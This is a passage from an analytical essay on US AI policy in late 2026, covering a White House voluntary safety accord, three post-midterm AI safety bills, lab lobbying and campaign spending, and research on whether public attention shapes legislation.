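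The companies that signed the accord promised internal controls, an independent auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies already did some of these things or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Axios' Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

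The accord looks a lot like the commitments of July 2023, and four companies signed both. Both times, a president responded to public worry by getting companies to make promises he could announce without Congress. One difference is that a White House body called the SI Force has since set a December 31 deadline for labs to hire their outside auditors.

The administration also has ways to punish a company that ignores it, such as export controls. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think that releasing a powerful model already requires the administration's approval in practice. So the accord may change what labs do even though it isn't law. It does much less for voters and their representatives, who could not read the White House's testing rules. On October 6, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still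 asking for them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won the November elections and will take the majority in Congress in January. Two days after the vote, the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). By December 4 there were three serious proposals. Hashim and colleagues consider two of them, MONITOR and SAFE AI, the strongest so far.

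| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Power over releases | Government could block dangerous models | Government would have to approve each advanced model | Commerce Secretary could block dangerous models |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes, Celeste Maloy |
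| Form on December 4 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR's licensing system resembles the one Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

SAFE AI goes furthest. It would make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party. Officials could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. For comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos only eight months before the draft appeared.

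None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so a bill published in December of an election year is mainly a starting proposal for the next Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills then, and Trump can veto any that pass.

### What else could explain the new bills

The break-ins are the strongest rival explanation for the new bills. They came first, they prompted hearing requests and letters, and senators kept referring to them. Andy Kim, for example, cited the labs' disclosures when he spoke for Warner's bill. But Irwin found Congress idle seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents alone had not been enough. The end of the Senate's recess on September 14 could also explain the later activity, since senators would have had more to say about AI once they were back at work, even without Coxon's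 post.

The House had one working week left before the November election, so there was hardly any time to pass a bill. The election result then changed what sponsors had to include. The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors and would have overridden state laws. The revised version has no Republican sponsors and would not override state laws. Jay Obernolte, who led the original, is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from all three bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That may be right, but Democrats who expect to be in the majority also have less reason to make concessions to Republicans.

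Opposition to data centers probably influenced the White House more than Coxon did. According to Trump, executives at the September meeting agreed to offset local opposition by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs. Public anger has also produced its quickest binding results on data centers, with local opposition blocking or delaying dozens of projects in early 2026. Local officials are elected by the people who complain to them, and they can refuse a permit on their own authority, while nobody has comparable power over a training run.

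Finally, advocates and researchers had been talking to legislators in private for years. Adam Schiff is the clearest case. Five days after the post, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" from companies and workers in California, so Coxon did not introduce him to the idea. But Schiff opened his essay with the week's warnings, and less than three months later he introduced MONITOR. Attention may have made him treat an old concern as urgent.

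The British nonprofit ControlAI has tested private persuasion more systematically. By its own account, between late 2024 and May 2025 it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, most of whom knew little about AI. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This suggests that a small group can persuade politicians without a viral post, though those who accept a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who don't. The parliamentarians' support was evidently not enough to get a bill onto the government's agenda. The government had promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but at the end of 2025 it still had not published a bill.

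### Lobbying and campaign money

Labs lobby over what bills say as well as whether to pass any. Gold and Wu (2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*) report that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks in September. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) reports that by October 20 the company had said it would revise the draft.

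This is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of publicity changing a legislative proposal, and it took four days. The attention came from a few specialists who had read the text and could identify its faults. Coxon had a far larger audience but did not give them a specific text to correct.

Campaign spending is much higher than in 2023. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues cite a forecast that spending in 2028 will far exceed spending on the midterms.

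It is too early to know how this money affected the November elections. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory does not show that it failed. Research on other campaigns suggests that advertising changes few votes in general elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated the average persuasive effect at zero, although campaigns had more influence in primaries.

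Money could still matter by frightening politicians or by getting donors a hearing. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent over $100 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on ads that did not mention cryptocurrency. The next summer, Congress passed a law the industry wanted. This doesn't prove that the spending caused the law, but a politician who saw it might well avoid annoying the next rich industry. There is better evidence that donors get more access. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group revealed that they were donors.

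### How officials form their views

The surveys of local American officials in 2022 and 2023 show their views before and after ChatGPT's release. Over that year, support for government regulation of AI grew to a majority among Republican officials, while Democrats had supported it more strongly from the start. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Public attention may have contributed to the change, but the officials had also had a year to use ChatGPT. Local officials in 2023 also may not resemble members of Congress in 2026, who have far more lobbyists competing for their time.

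Officials respond to public opinion when they know what it is. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But officials often don't know what their constituents think. A 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that senior congressional staff misjudged constituents' opinions on several issues, and did worse when they relied more on business groups for information. A viral post might correct such a mistake, but it could also create one, because the people who share it are not a representative sample of a district's voters.

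Media coverage seems to influence what politicians say more than what they enact. Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed the research in 2006 and separated the symbolic agenda, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, from the substantive agenda of laws and budgets. They expected news coverage to affect speeches and questions more because these are quick and take little effort. The response to Coxon in September 2026 closely matches that expectation.

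### Did attention open the way to law?

People who think public attention affected legislation can point to how much the proposals changed between July and December. In July, the main House bill would have suspended state laws. By December, three bills left state laws alone, and one, backed by a Republican, would let officials limit how fast AI improves. The president went from using the word "hoax" to signing an accord in 15 days, and his staff then gave the labs a deadline. Legislation is also slow. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53, so the absence of new laws three months after Coxon's post proves little.

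A sceptic would point out that Congress has passed nothing, and that the Senate was asked to act only once, in a request from Warner that was blocked. The accord mostly repeats what companies had already promised. Much the same happened in 2023, when hearings, bills and voluntary commitments led to an executive order that lasted less than 15 months. By the time a new Congress can act, public attention may have moved elsewhere.

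The sceptics describe events up to December 4 more accurately than the optimists do. But the optimists' forecast has more support than a similar one would have had in 2023, because detailed bills now exist. If Kingdon was right, the next surge of attention will be more likely to produce a law than the last one was.

Drafting records could help determine how much the September warnings contributed. If Trahan's staff removed preemption from FRONTIER in mid-September, the warnings are a plausible cause, but if they removed it after November 3, the election is a more plausible one. Researchers could also count each member of Congress's mentions of AI catastrophes from July to December, dividing by working days to account for the recess. Comparing members whose districts have data center disputes with those whose districts don't would help separate anger about data centers from anger about AI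 risk.

The first half of 2027 will be a simpler test. Democrats will control the committees, so they will no longer be able to blame Johnson for a lack of hearings or votes. If a bill advances during a few months without a major incident, that would suggest that attention had permanently changed priorities. If the bills stall until a model breaks into an important system, incidents were probably the main cause of legislative action all along.

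Passing a federal law would not by itself prove the optimists right. Cruz wants any federal standard to address state laws, and a weak statute that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave the public knowing less about the labs than it does now.
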